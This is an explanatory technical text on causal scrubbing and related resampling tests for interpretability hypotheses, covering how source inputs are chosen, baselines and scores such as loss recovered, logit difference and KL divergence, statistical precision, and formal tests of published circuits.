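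The entropies confirm that in scrubbed runs, A's first digit and B's second digit share only the answer to "above 3?". In normal runs, one digit determines the other, so the pair has an entropy of 3.32 bits. Two independent digits would have 6.64 bits. In scrubbed runs, both digits are above 3 with probability 0.6, which leaves 36 equally likely pairs, and both are at most 3 with probability 0.4, which leaves 16. The pair's entropy is then 0.6 × log₂ 60 + 0.4 × log₂ 40, or about 5.67 bits. This is 0.97 bits less than for independent digits, and the difference equals the entropy of the answer to "above 3?".

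The proof of Lemma 1 starts with the fact that each source input, considered individually, is distributed like a draw from D. This is clearly true of the reference input. Every later source comes from the same equivalence class as the current input, and if the current input is distributed like a draw from D, each class comes up with its usual frequency. In the full digit dataset, for example, D's source comes from the "yes" class with probability 0.84 and the "no" class with probability 0.16. Each "yes" input then has probability 0.84/840 and each "no" input 0.16/160, which both equal 1/1,000. The same argument applies at every step down the tree. Since the sources for a node's parents must agree with the node's own source, the node receives the same values as in a normal run on that source.

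The proof of Theorem 2 uses a cut through the tree that separates the inputs from the output. At first the cut passes through the edges that lead into the output node. Lemma 1 determines the distribution of the values on these edges, so there is nothing to maximize yet. The cut then moves past one node at a time until it reaches the inputs.

Suppose it moves past a node u. Let s be the values going into u, t the value coming out, and w the values on all other edges in the cut. Since s determines t, the entropies satisfy

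H(s, w) = H(s) + H(t, w) − H(t) − MI(s; w | t).

MI(s; w | t) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information s and w share once t is known. It is never negative. Lemma 1 determines H(s) and H(t), and H(t, w) was already as large as possible before the move, so H(s, w) is as large as possible if the last term is zero. It is zero here because the algorithm draws a source to go with t without using the rest of the tree. The same reasoning applies at every node, so the joint entropy of the inputs is also at its maximum when the cut reaches them.

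Only one distribution reaches this maximum, at least when the number of possible inputs is finite. Entropy is strictly concave, so an equal mixture of two different distributions has a higher entropy than the average of their entropies. If two distributions tied for the maximum, their equal mixture would also satisfy the conditions of Lemma 1, because those conditions are linear, but its entropy would exceed the maximum.

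Chan and colleagues also derive from the proof that the entropy of the scrubbed inputs equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus the information lost at each of its nodes. In the dataset with x1 = x2, we can treat D′ as the output and ignore the irrelevant digits. D′ has an entropy of 0.97 bits and loses nothing, since its two inputs always agree. A′ and B′ each reduce 3.32 bits to 0.97, losing 2.35. The sum is 0.97 + 2.35 + 2.35 = 5.67 bits, as before. A hypothesis therefore permits more randomization when its nodes lose more information.

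However, the theorem takes the graphs as given. Splitting a node so that its parts can receive separate inputs removes constraints and changes the maximum.

### The cost of many paths

Treeification can take a lot of computation. In a network with a residual stream, a path can go through each layer or skip it, so L layers give at least 2^L paths. The two-layer example has four paths. A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 layers if we count attention and MLP layers separately, which gives more than 16 million paths even if we treat each attention layer as a single node.

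Causal scrubbing does not have to follow every path through the network. Wherever it reaches an unimportant parent, it runs the network normally on one random input and goes no further along that path. The amount of computation depends on the size of the interpretation, so a hypothesis with a few important nodes can take little computation to test, even on a large network. But if the interpretation is deep and densely connected, the algorithm recomputes each important node once for every path from it to the output. In the comments on Redwood Research's main post, a team member confirmed that the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation in the worst case, and said that there had been several efforts to fix this.

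*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) considers causal scrubbing impractical for "somewhat complicated causal hypotheses" because each path requires part of a run of the network. Its own method, ACDC, searches for circuits automatically and tests only hypotheses in which a path either matters or doesn't. Each hypothesis is quick to test, but the search can still take a long time because a realistic model has so many edges. Path patching similarly saves computation because it needs only a reference input and one random input per run.

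These methods take less compute, but they leave out the claims about what each part computes. A researcher who wants to keep those claims can instead merge nodes of the interpretation, which reduces the number of paths but makes the hypothesis less specific.

Buck Shlegeris later guessed that Redwood had needed a recursive algorithm. He thought the method's main contribution was to give a single number for a whole explanation, and he saw no way to get one without making all the swaps at once. Testing each claim separately would take much less work, but would leave the researcher with a list of results and no obvious way to combine them.

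### When no other input agrees

Step 3 draws from all inputs that agree with the current one, including the current input itself. If no other input agrees, the algorithm draws the current input again, the swap changes nothing, and the run looks like a success.

This happens with combinations of discrete features as well as with continuous ones. Redwood gives the example of a hypothesis about a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A dataset of web pages probably contains only one such text. The hypothesis predicts that any other text with the same names in the same places would work equally well, but causal scrubbing can't check this without a second text.

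A researcher can detect the problem by counting the inputs available at each draw. In the digit example, every class for A, B and D has at least 160 members, so the algorithm rarely draws the same input twice. If most classes at some node have only one member, a good score provides hardly any evidence about that node.

Searching a larger dataset can help, but it is slow when the property is rare. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws inputs at random and discards those without the required property. If one input in a million has the property, this takes a million draws on average. Redwood suggests producing suitable inputs another way. In the example with the names, a researcher could write new texts with those names in the required positions. These texts should resemble the original dataset in other respects, or a drop in performance might only mean that the network handles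 the new texts differently.

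## Choosing the inputs to resample from

Resampling removes only the information that varies across the source inputs. If every source input shares a property with the reference input, swapping activations preserves the information about that property. A part of the network that carries only shared information therefore looks unimportant, even if the network relies on it heavily.

The digit network shows how large the effect can be. Under the false hypothesis that only A matters, the scrubbed model was right 80.8% of the time, because B's activation came from a random input. If the experimenter uses only sources with the same second digit as the reference input, the accuracy rises to 100%. For the reference (2, 7, 1), for example, B's activation might come from (9, 7, 4) or (0, 7, 5). B outputs "yes" on both, as it does on the reference, so the network correctly answers "true". The network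 still needs B for the 24% of inputs on which only the second digit is above 3, but no swap changes the digit that B uses.

A partial overlap has a smaller effect. If a random half of the runs use sources with the same second digit and the other half use any source, the accuracy is 90.4%.

Sources can also resemble one another without resembling the reference input. If they all have a second digit above 3, B always outputs "yes" and the network always outputs "true", which is correct for 84% of reference inputs. The table compares four ways of choosing the sources, for the same network and two false hypotheses.

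| Allowed sources | "Only A matters" | "Nothing matters" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 inputs | 80.8% | 73.1% |
| Same second digit as the reference | 100% | 80.8% |
| Second digit above 3 | 84% | 84% |
| Second digit at most 3 | 76% | 56.8% |

With sources from the third row, the test can't distinguish a hypothesis that is partly right from one that explains nothing.

Redwood Research draws the sources for unimportant parts at random from the whole dataset. It takes "unimportant" to mean that later parts of the network may rely on the general range and spread of the activations, but not on which activation goes with which input. It does not mean that the network never uses the activation, since replacing activations with huge numbers would wreck almost any real network. A random draw keeps the usual spread and breaks the link to the input. In the last two rows of the table, the spread changes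 as well, because B gives the same output every time.

### Sources for a sentence about John and Mary

Researchers often illustrate the choice of sources for language models with the indirect-object task, which Wang and colleagues used to study GPT-2. The prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the model should continue with "Mary". To do this, it has to predict that a name comes next, track the names in the sentence, detect that John appears twice, and choose the other name. The source text determines which of these steps a swap can disturb.

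| Source | Example | What it shares with the reference | Claim about an unimportant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training text | "The recipe calls for two cups of" | Almost nothing | It contributes nothing specific to this text |
| The task dataset | "After Tom and Anna left the office, Anna gave a book to" | Two names, one of them repeated | It carries nothing relevant that differs between examples of the task |
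| Inputs that agree on a claimed feature | "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice gave a ball to" | The first name is the repeated one | It carries nothing relevant except which name is repeated, the first or the second |
| A matched corrupted prompt | "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol bought flowers for" | All the words except the names | It carries nothing relevant about the names or their repetition |

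Resampling from arbitrary training text removes the most information. A part that detects that a name comes next would then look important, which is useful to a researcher who wants to explain the whole prediction. But a researcher who only wants to know why the model gives Mary a higher probability than John would end up with many parts that do general work on grammar and style. Also, if some activations come from a sentence about a store and others from a recipe, later parts receive combinations that never occurred in training, and the output may get worse for this reason alone.

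By default, causal scrubbing draws both the reference and source inputs from the task dataset D. All sources then require a name as the next word, so a part that only signals "a name comes next" appears unimportant. This choice is reasonable if the researcher wants to explain the differences between examples, but the explanation doesn't cover everything the model needs for the task.

For the important parts of a hypothesis, the tester chooses sources that share the claimed feature with the original input. In the example, the claim might be that a certain attention head records only whether the first or the second name is repeated. The source can then have different names, a different place and a different object, and the later parts of the network should still find the right name in the original sentence.

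A matched corrupted prompt copies the reference prompt except for the detail under study. In the indirect-object task, the usual version replaces the names with three different ones. No name is repeated, so the sentence no longer indicates which name should come next. The other words are identical, so any change in the output after a swap must come from the names. Matching also keeps the positions aligned. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses only names that are a single token in all the models it tests. If a replacement name took two tokens instead of one, every later word would move by one position, and the experimenter would replace the activation at "store" with the one at "the".

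A researcher could also swap the roles and use "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for" as the source. This prompt still contains both names, so a part that only records which people the sentence mentions would look unimportant. With the three-name prompt, the same part could look important, because its activation would change from John and Mary to Alice, Bob and Carol. Neither result is wrong, because the first test changes only the roles, while the second also changes the names.

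Mueller and colleagues write that the source input largely defines the task. In their example, the source is the sentence with a name replaced by a random one. The task is then to prefer the correct name to a random one, which is different from producing the correct name.

### Fixed pairs and filtered pairs

The benchmark therefore gives each example its own fixed source inputs, across four tasks (the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions). Research groups that compare methods on it make the same swaps, so a difference between their scores can't come from different sources. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes the same fixed pairing.

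Fixed pairs make results comparable but limit what the results cover. Causal scrubbing draws new sources in every run, so it averages over many alternatives to each reference input. If an example has only a few fixed sources, a quirk in one of them can affect the result every time. The benchmark's private test set offers some protection against overfitting because its indirect-object sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test data.

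The network should also be able to do the task on the source inputs. Mueller and colleagues generally require this, and they report the models' accuracy on both kinds of input. GPT-2 Small answers 92% of their benchmark's indirect-object examples correctly but only 6% of the simpler multiple-choice questions. Swapping activations between two of these multiple-choice questions would mostly move information between runs in which the model answers incorrectly.

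With multiple-choice questions, a source input can also match the original in different ways. One question in the benchmark states that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with "brown" as option D of four. A source can keep "brown" as the right answer but move it to another letter, or keep D as the right letter but make another colour correct. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses both kinds of source. If a part of the model represents only the chosen colour, changing the letter should leave its activation almost unchanged. An experimenter who used only sources of that kind could therefore conclude that the part does nothing, although changing the colour would reveal its role.

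Some researchers also discard pairs after seeing how the model handles them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, scores each pair by how much performance a swap restores, as a fraction of the difference in performance between the original and corrupted prompts. The study keeps only pairs where this difference exceeds 0.5 and performance on the original prompt is positive.

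Filtering out pairs in which the corruption hardly affected the model makes the score more stable, because the score is a fraction with the corruption's effect as its denominator. If that effect is 0.1, a random fluctuation of 0.05 changes the score by 50 percentage points, but if it is 1, the same fluctuation changes the score by only 5. However, the filter also changes which inputs the result describes, and the removed pairs may be those in which the model got its answer some other way. A paper that uses such a filter should state how many pairs it removed.

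### Properties that occur together

Redwood Research points out that if two properties of an input always occur together in a dataset, grouping the inputs by either one gives the same equivalence classes, and that if they usually occur together, causal scrubbing will hardly penalize a researcher for confusing them.

A wrong claim can score almost as well as the correct one if the features they name are strongly correlated in the dataset. Suppose a network's task is to report whether the first digit of its input is above 3, and its only relevant part, A, detects this. A researcher wrongly claims that A checks whether the second digit is above 3. To test the claim, the experimenter replaces A's activation with one from another input that matches the original on whether the second digit is above 3. If the two digits are independent, and each is above 3 in 60% of inputs, the network is right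 52% of the time after the swap, and the mistake is obvious. But if the two checks give the same answer on 98% of the inputs in the dataset, the network is right 96.1% of the time, less than four percentage points below the correct claim's score of 100%.

Redwood calls confusing two properties a common way for a hypothesis to be partially correct, and says how much this matters depends on the kind of reliability the researcher needs. Such an explanation may be good enough for predicting behaviour on similar inputs, but it will fail on inputs that have one property without the other.

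The recursion sometimes exposes the error by itself. If the hypothesis also specifies that A reads only the second digit, the algorithm takes the first digit from another random input. The accuracy then falls to 52% even on the dataset with the 98% overlap, because A runs on digits from two different inputs. This works because the two properties depend on different parts of the input. Properties of a whole string, such as its nesting depth and its number of closing parentheses, can't be separated by taking some characters from another string.

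To test which of two properties a component responds to, the researcher needs inputs in which only one of them is present. Suppose every string in a dataset of parentheses is either balanced or fails both of the classifier's checks, on nesting depth and on equal counts. Swapping whole activations could not then show which check head 2.1 performs. The string "())(" distinguishes the two checks because it has equal counts but its depth falls below zero. If head 2.1 checked only the counts, its activation on this string should work equally well in a run on "(())". If it checks the depth, as Redwood claims, the swap should make the network more likely to call "(())" unbalanced.

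The same method works for language. If the repeated name always comes first in the prompts, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", a model could succeed by copying the second name, without detecting any repetition. The researcher can add prompts that begin "When Mary and John" but are otherwise the same. In general, a dataset should contain inputs with both properties, only the first, only the second, and neither, with enough inputs in each group to supply sources. If the properties are also statistically independent in the dataset, neither helps predict the other.

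However, some of these inputs may be unlike anything in the network's training data. The network may process them in an unusual way, so that a correct explanation of its normal behaviour fails the test. In the comments on Redwood's post, a team member warned that this could happen in a proposed test where swaps are expected to change the behaviour. A hypothesis could fail that test even if it was right about the distribution it was meant for.

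A researcher can partly check for this by running the unmodified network on the new inputs. If its accuracy is much lower on them, a poor score after the swaps is hard to interpret. If its accuracy is the same, the network can still do the task, though it may be using a different mechanism. Reporting results on the new inputs separately from the rest also helps, because a single average would hide any difference.

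### Cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) deliberately separated two such properties. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In the training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so heading for the cheese was almost the same as heading for the corner. Mini and colleagues instead placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. In about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71% of the time. In many of the others it went to the corner.

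The researchers then looked for the part of the network that represents the position of the cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. They picked out 11 channels by eye whose activations seemed to follow the cheese around the maze. They hypothesized that these channels affect the behaviour only through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

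To test the hypothesis that 11 channels in a maze-solving network track the location of the cheese, researchers replaced the activations of those channels with activations from another maze. If the hypothesis is right, a source maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference, even if its walls are completely different. A source maze with the cheese somewhere else should often change the network's route.

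For their main measurement, Mini and colleagues used 200 mazes and examined the network's most likely move at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. This move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The position of the cheese therefore accounts for much of what the channels contribute, but not all of it, because the 11% would then be close to zero. They conclude that the channels also have a weak influence through other features of the maze.

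In a separate measurement on 30 mazes, the researchers computed how much the swaps changed the network's move probabilities, averaged over all free squares of the maze. As a control, they repeated the swaps with 11 randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Source maze with cheese in the same place | Random source maze |
|---|---|---|
| 11 channels that seem to follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
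| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese in the source maze mattered only for the selected channels, which supports the hypothesis. But replacing those channels with values from a source with the cheese in the right place still caused about 70% as much change as using a random source, and more change than replacing random channels. Mini and colleagues describe the result as somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest they may have picked channels that influence the network's moves more strongly in general.

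The choice of sources may also have contributed. The procedure for this measurement generated new source mazes for each channel, so the 11 activations came from mazes with different walls. If later parts of the network rely on these channels carrying consistent information about the walls, the mixture could disrupt them even when the cheese is in the right place. Using one source maze for all 11 channels would have tested the claim about the cheese without this complication.

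The percentages are small because they are averages over the whole maze. At most squares the best move is probably the same wherever the cheese is, so even a large effect at a few squares barely changes the average. Without the decision-square results, a reader could conclude that the channels hardly matter.

### The same task with rarer words

The choice of inputs affects both the search for an explanation and its test. Franco and colleagues found that differently worded indirect-object prompts lead to systematically different circuits, but changing the wording also changes the structure of the prompt, such as the order of the names. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) later examined the effect of input choice in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task whose words they could vary without changing the task.

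Each text in the copying task consists of five random words, a target word, ten other random words, and the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into groups by how often they occur in the public training data of the Pythia language models. They used four of these groups, each with 703 words and the same distribution of word lengths. Each group served as one condition, and a fifth condition drew words from all four groups in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models and each condition, the researchers generated three separate sets of texts and used ACDC to search for a circuit on each set, which gave 75 circuits.

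ACDC needs a source text for every reference text. Here the source was a matched corrupted prompt in which five random words from the same frequency group replaced the repeated words. The first 16 words were the same in both texts. In these models, activations at each position depend only on the words up to that position, so the activations at the first 16 positions are also identical, and swapping them changes nothing. For example, the activations at the target's position may encode which word came before it. Swapping them would leave that information unchanged, even if copying depends on it.

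The sources also use words of the same frequency as the reference text. A part of the model that only signals that words are rare would therefore tend to look unimportant in every condition. Taking the replacement words from a different frequency group would have revealed such parts, but it would also have changed the task from explaining how the model copies a word to explaining how it reacts to a word's rarity.

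The circuits depended on the words. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that occur in either. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency group and 0.366 for circuits from different groups. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models, but never larger than 0.032. Circuits found from different texts in the same group therefore shared fewer than half of the edges that occurred in either, and switching to another group lowered the overlap only slightly.

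Most of these differences had little effect on performance. Circuits from the largest model averaged 88% accuracy on the frequency group in which ACDC had found them and 86% on the others. The other models had similar gaps of two or three percentage points. The largest model had one larger discrepancy. Its circuits from the two groups of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, but its circuits from the common words were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words had more edges and included most of the edges in the circuits for common words. In a second task, on subject-verb agreement, the difference was reversed in four of the five models, which suggests that it isn't a general effect of word frequency.

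The study also compared each of the 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. A circuit no better than a random set would have only a 1 in 101 chance of coming first, so ACDC clearly found edges that matter for copying. This is a fairly low bar, though, because the random edges didn't have to be connected, and a set without a continuous path from input to output can't perform the task. The comparison also doesn't test whether different frequency groups rely on different mechanisms.

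A separate control comes closer to answering that question. The researchers started with a core of edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions, then added edges from one group's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that group and by 73.3 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. The paper describes the added edges as unique to one group, but the gain equals the entire difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, so they probably include all of the circuit's edges outside the core. Either way, edges selected using one group of words helped almost as much on the others.

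The small remaining advantage on a circuit's own group, 1.6 to 2.9 points depending on the model, is harder to interpret. The authors suspect that resampling itself produces it, since it vanishes when they set the activations to zero instead. But the three largest models perform close to chance when the activations are zeroed, so there is little left to compare.

The method might also be unable to detect different mechanisms. A control experiment tested this possibility with small transformers trained on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each text indicated whether to copy a word from the text or recall an answer memorized in training. In six models, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. The circuits ACDC then found had an average overlap of 0.211 between the rules, compared with 0.789 between repeated searches for the same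 rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore distinguish two clearly separate mechanisms, although it could still miss a small difference between frequency groups.

Researchers should repeat the search with new texts before drawing conclusions from a circuit diagram. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the edges recurred in all three searches within a frequency group. A researcher who had run only one search per group could have mistaken this variation for specialization. Keeping only the edges that most searches selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

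### What to report about the sources

Readers need the following facts about the source inputs to interpret the result of a resampling test:

- The dataset or program that supplied the sources, and the rule for drawing from it, including the probabilities if they were unequal.
- The properties that every source shared with its reference input, such as wording, length or word frequency. The test can't detect parts that carry only these.
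- The properties that usually occurred together in the dataset, and how many inputs had one without the other.
- Whether each reference input had fixed sources or new ones in each run, and how many different inputs were available for each swap.
- Which parts of the network received their activations from the same source.
- Any filter on the pairs, with the number of pairs before and after.
- The unmodified network's performance on the source inputs, separately for any that the researchers constructed.
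- The number of independent sets of inputs, and how much the score or the circuit varied between them.

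## Turning the results into a score

Causal scrubbing produces an average loss for the scrubbed model, but whether a loss of 0.9 is good depends on the task. Researchers therefore place it on a scale from a baseline (0%) to the original network (100%). The result is the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss) × 100%.

In the digit example, suppose the network gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer it chooses. The loss is then 0.01 for a right answer and 4.61 for a wrong one. Under the false hypothesis that only A matters, the scrubbed model was right 80.8% of the time, so its average loss is 0.892. Under the hypothesis that nothing matters, it was right 73.1% of the time, so its average loss is 1.245. If we use 1.245 as the baseline, the first hypothesis recovers (1.245 − 0.892) / (1.245 − 0.010), or 28.6%, of the loss.

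The score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so it is not a true percentage. With a baseline loss of 1.2 and an original loss of 0.4, a scrubbed loss of 1.3 gives −12.5% and a scrubbed loss of 0.3 gives 112.5%. A score above 100% is no better than 100%, because if the hypothesis is correct, the swaps should change nothing. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* therefore treats a scrubbed loss well below the original as a sign that the hypothesis is wrong. For example, the swaps may have disabled a part that makes the network worse on this dataset. Redwood Research calls the score an arithmetic aid for comparing losses and considers it "not very meaningful as a fraction".

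### Choosing the baseline

Redwood Research sets its baseline by shuffling the correct labels among the inputs and scoring the network's usual outputs against the shuffled labels. The empty hypothesis, that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs, therefore scores exactly 0%.

However, shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat. A network that is confident and often wrong has a higher loss than one that ignores its input and always gives the same sensible probability. In the digit example, 84% of the labels are "true", and always guessing 84% gives a loss of only 0.440. The table shows how the choice of baseline affects the score of the same hypothesis.

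| Baseline | Baseline loss | Score of "only A matters" |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, shuffled labels | 1.245 | 28.6% |
| Constant guess of 84% "true" | 0.440 | −105% |
| Network with A's activation taken from a random input | 0.892 | 0% |

This happened with the parenthesis classifier, where a hypothesis that recovered 72% of the loss on the shuffled-label scale still had a higher loss than a constant guess.

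A scrubbed model can score below zero against the constant guess and still retain some information about the input. In the digit example, the scrubbed model answers "false" on 40% of the inputs whose label is "false" and on only 11% of the others. Its loss is high because it is just as confident as the original network but makes more mistakes. Redwood chose shuffled labels because it wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses, and a constant guess does not represent those guesses.

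The third baseline, a network with one part ablated, suits claims about that part alone. Suppose a researcher makes a claim about A and leaves B untouched. Even if the claim is worthless and A's activation comes from a random input, B keeps the accuracy at 80.8%. The claim would then recover 28.6% of the loss on the shuffled-label scale, but 0% on the scale that starts from the ablated network.

Because of these differences, a paper should report the baseline loss and the original loss along with the percentage, so that readers can convert the score to another scale.

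### Logit difference, accuracy and KL divergence

Researchers who study circuits often use the logit difference instead of the loss. Logits are the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. In the sentence about John and Mary, the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The formula for the fraction recovered has the same form as before:

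logit difference recovered = (scrubbed difference − baseline difference) / (original difference − baseline difference).

*A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a documentation page for a set of interpretability tests, describes a score for single components. The experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, restores one component's activation from the original prompt, and computes how much of the lost logit difference returns. According to the page, the result depends on the ablation method and the prompts.

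The same swap can score very differently on different measures. Suppose a model chooses between only two answers, and a swap reduces its logit difference from 10 to 5. The baseline is a difference of 0, at which both answers are equally likely.

| Measure | Original | After the swap | Baseline | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Log loss | 0.00005 | 0.0067 | 0.69 | 99% |
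| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The probability of the right answer has fallen only from 99.995% to 99.3%, so the loss hardly changes, but the logit difference has halved. The logit difference is therefore useful for finding parts that contribute to an answer that already has a high probability. However, it compares only two tokens. A part that makes names in general more likely raises both names' logits equally, so it has no effect on the logit difference. If a swap made the model predict "the" instead of a name, the logit difference might not change either.

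Accuracy measures how often a scrubbed model chooses the right answer, however narrowly. Log loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and it penalizes confident mistakes most.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the scrubbed model's output with the original model's output, so it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. If p is the original probability of an answer and q is its probability after the swaps, the divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all answers. It is zero when the two outputs are identical and only about 0.006 in the table's example. But if the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the scrubbed model gives it 0.9, the divergence is 0.31, even though the loss has improved. KL divergence therefore measures how closely the scrubbed model matches the original, including where the original is uncertain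 or wrong.

### Averages and agreement on individual inputs

An average can stay the same while the individual outputs change. Suppose A in the digit network really checks whether the first digit is above 4, but the labels still use a threshold of 3. The network then wrongly answers "false" on the 40 of 1,000 inputs where the first digit is 4 and the second is at most 3, so its accuracy is 96%.

A researcher proposes the usual hypothesis, in which A checks whether the first digit is above 3, so the algorithm treats a 4 as interchangeable with the digits from 5 to 9. When A should output "yes", the first digit of its source is a 4 one time in six, and A outputs "no" instead. This causes an error only if B also outputs "no". The source for D has a first digit above 3 and a second digit of at most 3 in 24% of runs, so the scrubbed model is wrong in 24%/6 = 4% of runs. Its accuracy is also 96%,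 and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

But the mistakes are on different inputs. The original network always fails on the same 40 inputs, whereas the scrubbed model fails on each input labelled "true" in 1 out of 21 runs.

| Reference inputs | Share | Original answer | How often the scrubbed model agrees | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "false" | 16% | false | 100% | 16.0% |
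| Label "true", original right | 80% | true | 20/21 | 76.2% |
| Label "true", original wrong | 4% | false | 1/21 | 0.2% |

The two models agree on 92.4% of inputs. Correcting the threshold in the hypothesis to 4 leaves the accuracy at 96% but raises the agreement to 100%, so only agreement can distinguish the right hypothesis from the wrong one.

Redwood Research considered comparing the full distribution of outputs but preferred the expected loss, because noise may drive part of a network's behaviour and an explanation of the full distribution would have to cover that noise too. For example, a randomly initialized network does nothing interesting, but a full explanation would still have to account for its particular output on every input.

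A reader commenting on the appendix objected that a hypothesis can get a perfect score even when scrubbing turns the network into a different function. Suppose a network has learned to output sin(x), and a researcher tests it on data where the target is always 0. A scrubbed model that outputs cos(x) has the same mean squared error, because both functions are equally far from zero on average. The reader suggested measuring how much scrubbing changes each output, which would also work on unlabeled data.

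A member of the team replied that researchers can choose the measure to suit their question. Someone who wants to know why the network fits sin(x) should measure its distance from sin(x). Someone who measures the squared error from zero is asking why the network does as badly as it does, and cos(x) does equally badly. The reader answered that in practice nobody knows beforehand that the network computes sin(x), and asked why researchers shouldn't require both a similar loss and similar outputs.

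The team member agreed that this would reject more wrong hypotheses but said it would not solve the problem. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation with a single sine term gives exactly the right outputs but misses two parts that cancel. People also care about the loss itself, and rarely about the distance from the original outputs.

This defence is strongest for networks with a high loss, where much of the output may be noise. As the reader pointed out, the two measures converge when the original loss is close to zero, because a scrubbed model can then match it only by giving nearly the same answers. For losses in between, reporting agreement next to the loss takes almost no extra work, since the experimenter has already computed both models' outputs. The team member similarly advised that an explanation that does well on one measure and badly on all others has probably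 been fitted to that measure.

### How many runs a score needs

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. In the digit example with the hypothesis "only A matters", individual losses have a standard deviation of 1.81, because nearly all are either 0.01 or 4.61. After 1,000 runs, the average has a standard error of 0.057, or 4.6 percentage points of loss recovered, so the score of 28.6% could easily have been 24% or 33%. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take more than 21,000 runs.

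The accuracy's standard error also depends on how the experimenter divides the runs among reference inputs. For this hypothesis, 1,000 runs with a new reference input each time give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Using only 100 reference inputs, with ten draws of sources for each, raises it to 2.6 points. Unlimited draws for those 100 inputs would only reduce it to 2.4, because some inputs are harder than others and 100 is a small sample. New reference inputs are therefore usually a better use of computation than more draws for the old ones.

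To compare two hypotheses, the experimenter should use the same reference inputs for both, and the same source inputs wherever both hypotheses permit them. An unusually difficult draw then lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Suppose two hypotheses have accuracies of 80.8% and 80.3%. With 10,000 separate runs for each, the difference has a standard error of 0.56 points, which is larger than the difference. If the runs share their inputs and exactly one of the two scrubbed models is correct on only 2% of them, the standard error falls to 0.14 points.

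As with the filtered pairs, a small denominator makes the score for an individual input unstable, so the averaging method matters. Suppose a corruption lowers performance by 1 on one input and by 0.01 on another, and the circuit restores 0.9 on the first but makes the second worse by 0.04. The scores are 90% and −400%, with a mean of −155%. Adding the numerators and denominators separately before dividing gives 0.86/1.01, or 85%. Loss recovered uses this method, since it averages the losses before dividing.

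### Formal tests for circuits

A small standard error shows that a score is precise but not that it is high enough to be impressive. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five statistical tests for this purpose. Three of them check whether a circuit has the properties of an ideal one:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the inputs and worse on the other half. The test rejects equivalence if the share of wins is reliably outside the range from 40% to 60%.
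- Independence: the rest of the model, without the circuit, should have lost all information about the task. The test rejects this if its scores on individual inputs are still statistically related to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: every edge should matter. For comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing most of these random edges.

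The tests were applied to six published circuits. Two were synthetic, from programs compiled directly into transformers, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from trained models.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | Two-layer transformer | fail | pass | pass |
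| Variable names in Python documentation | Four-layer transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |
| Later years ("from 1973 to 19…") | GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |

None of the circuits from trained models was equivalent to its model. The indirect-object circuit came closest, scoring better than GPT-2 on 24% of inputs, while the induction circuit scored better than its model on only 3%. It is unclear whether the Python circuit passed the minimality test. The main text lists it as passing, but the appendix lists only the induction and synthetic circuits and reports that fewer than half of the Python circuit's edges could be distinguished from the random ones.

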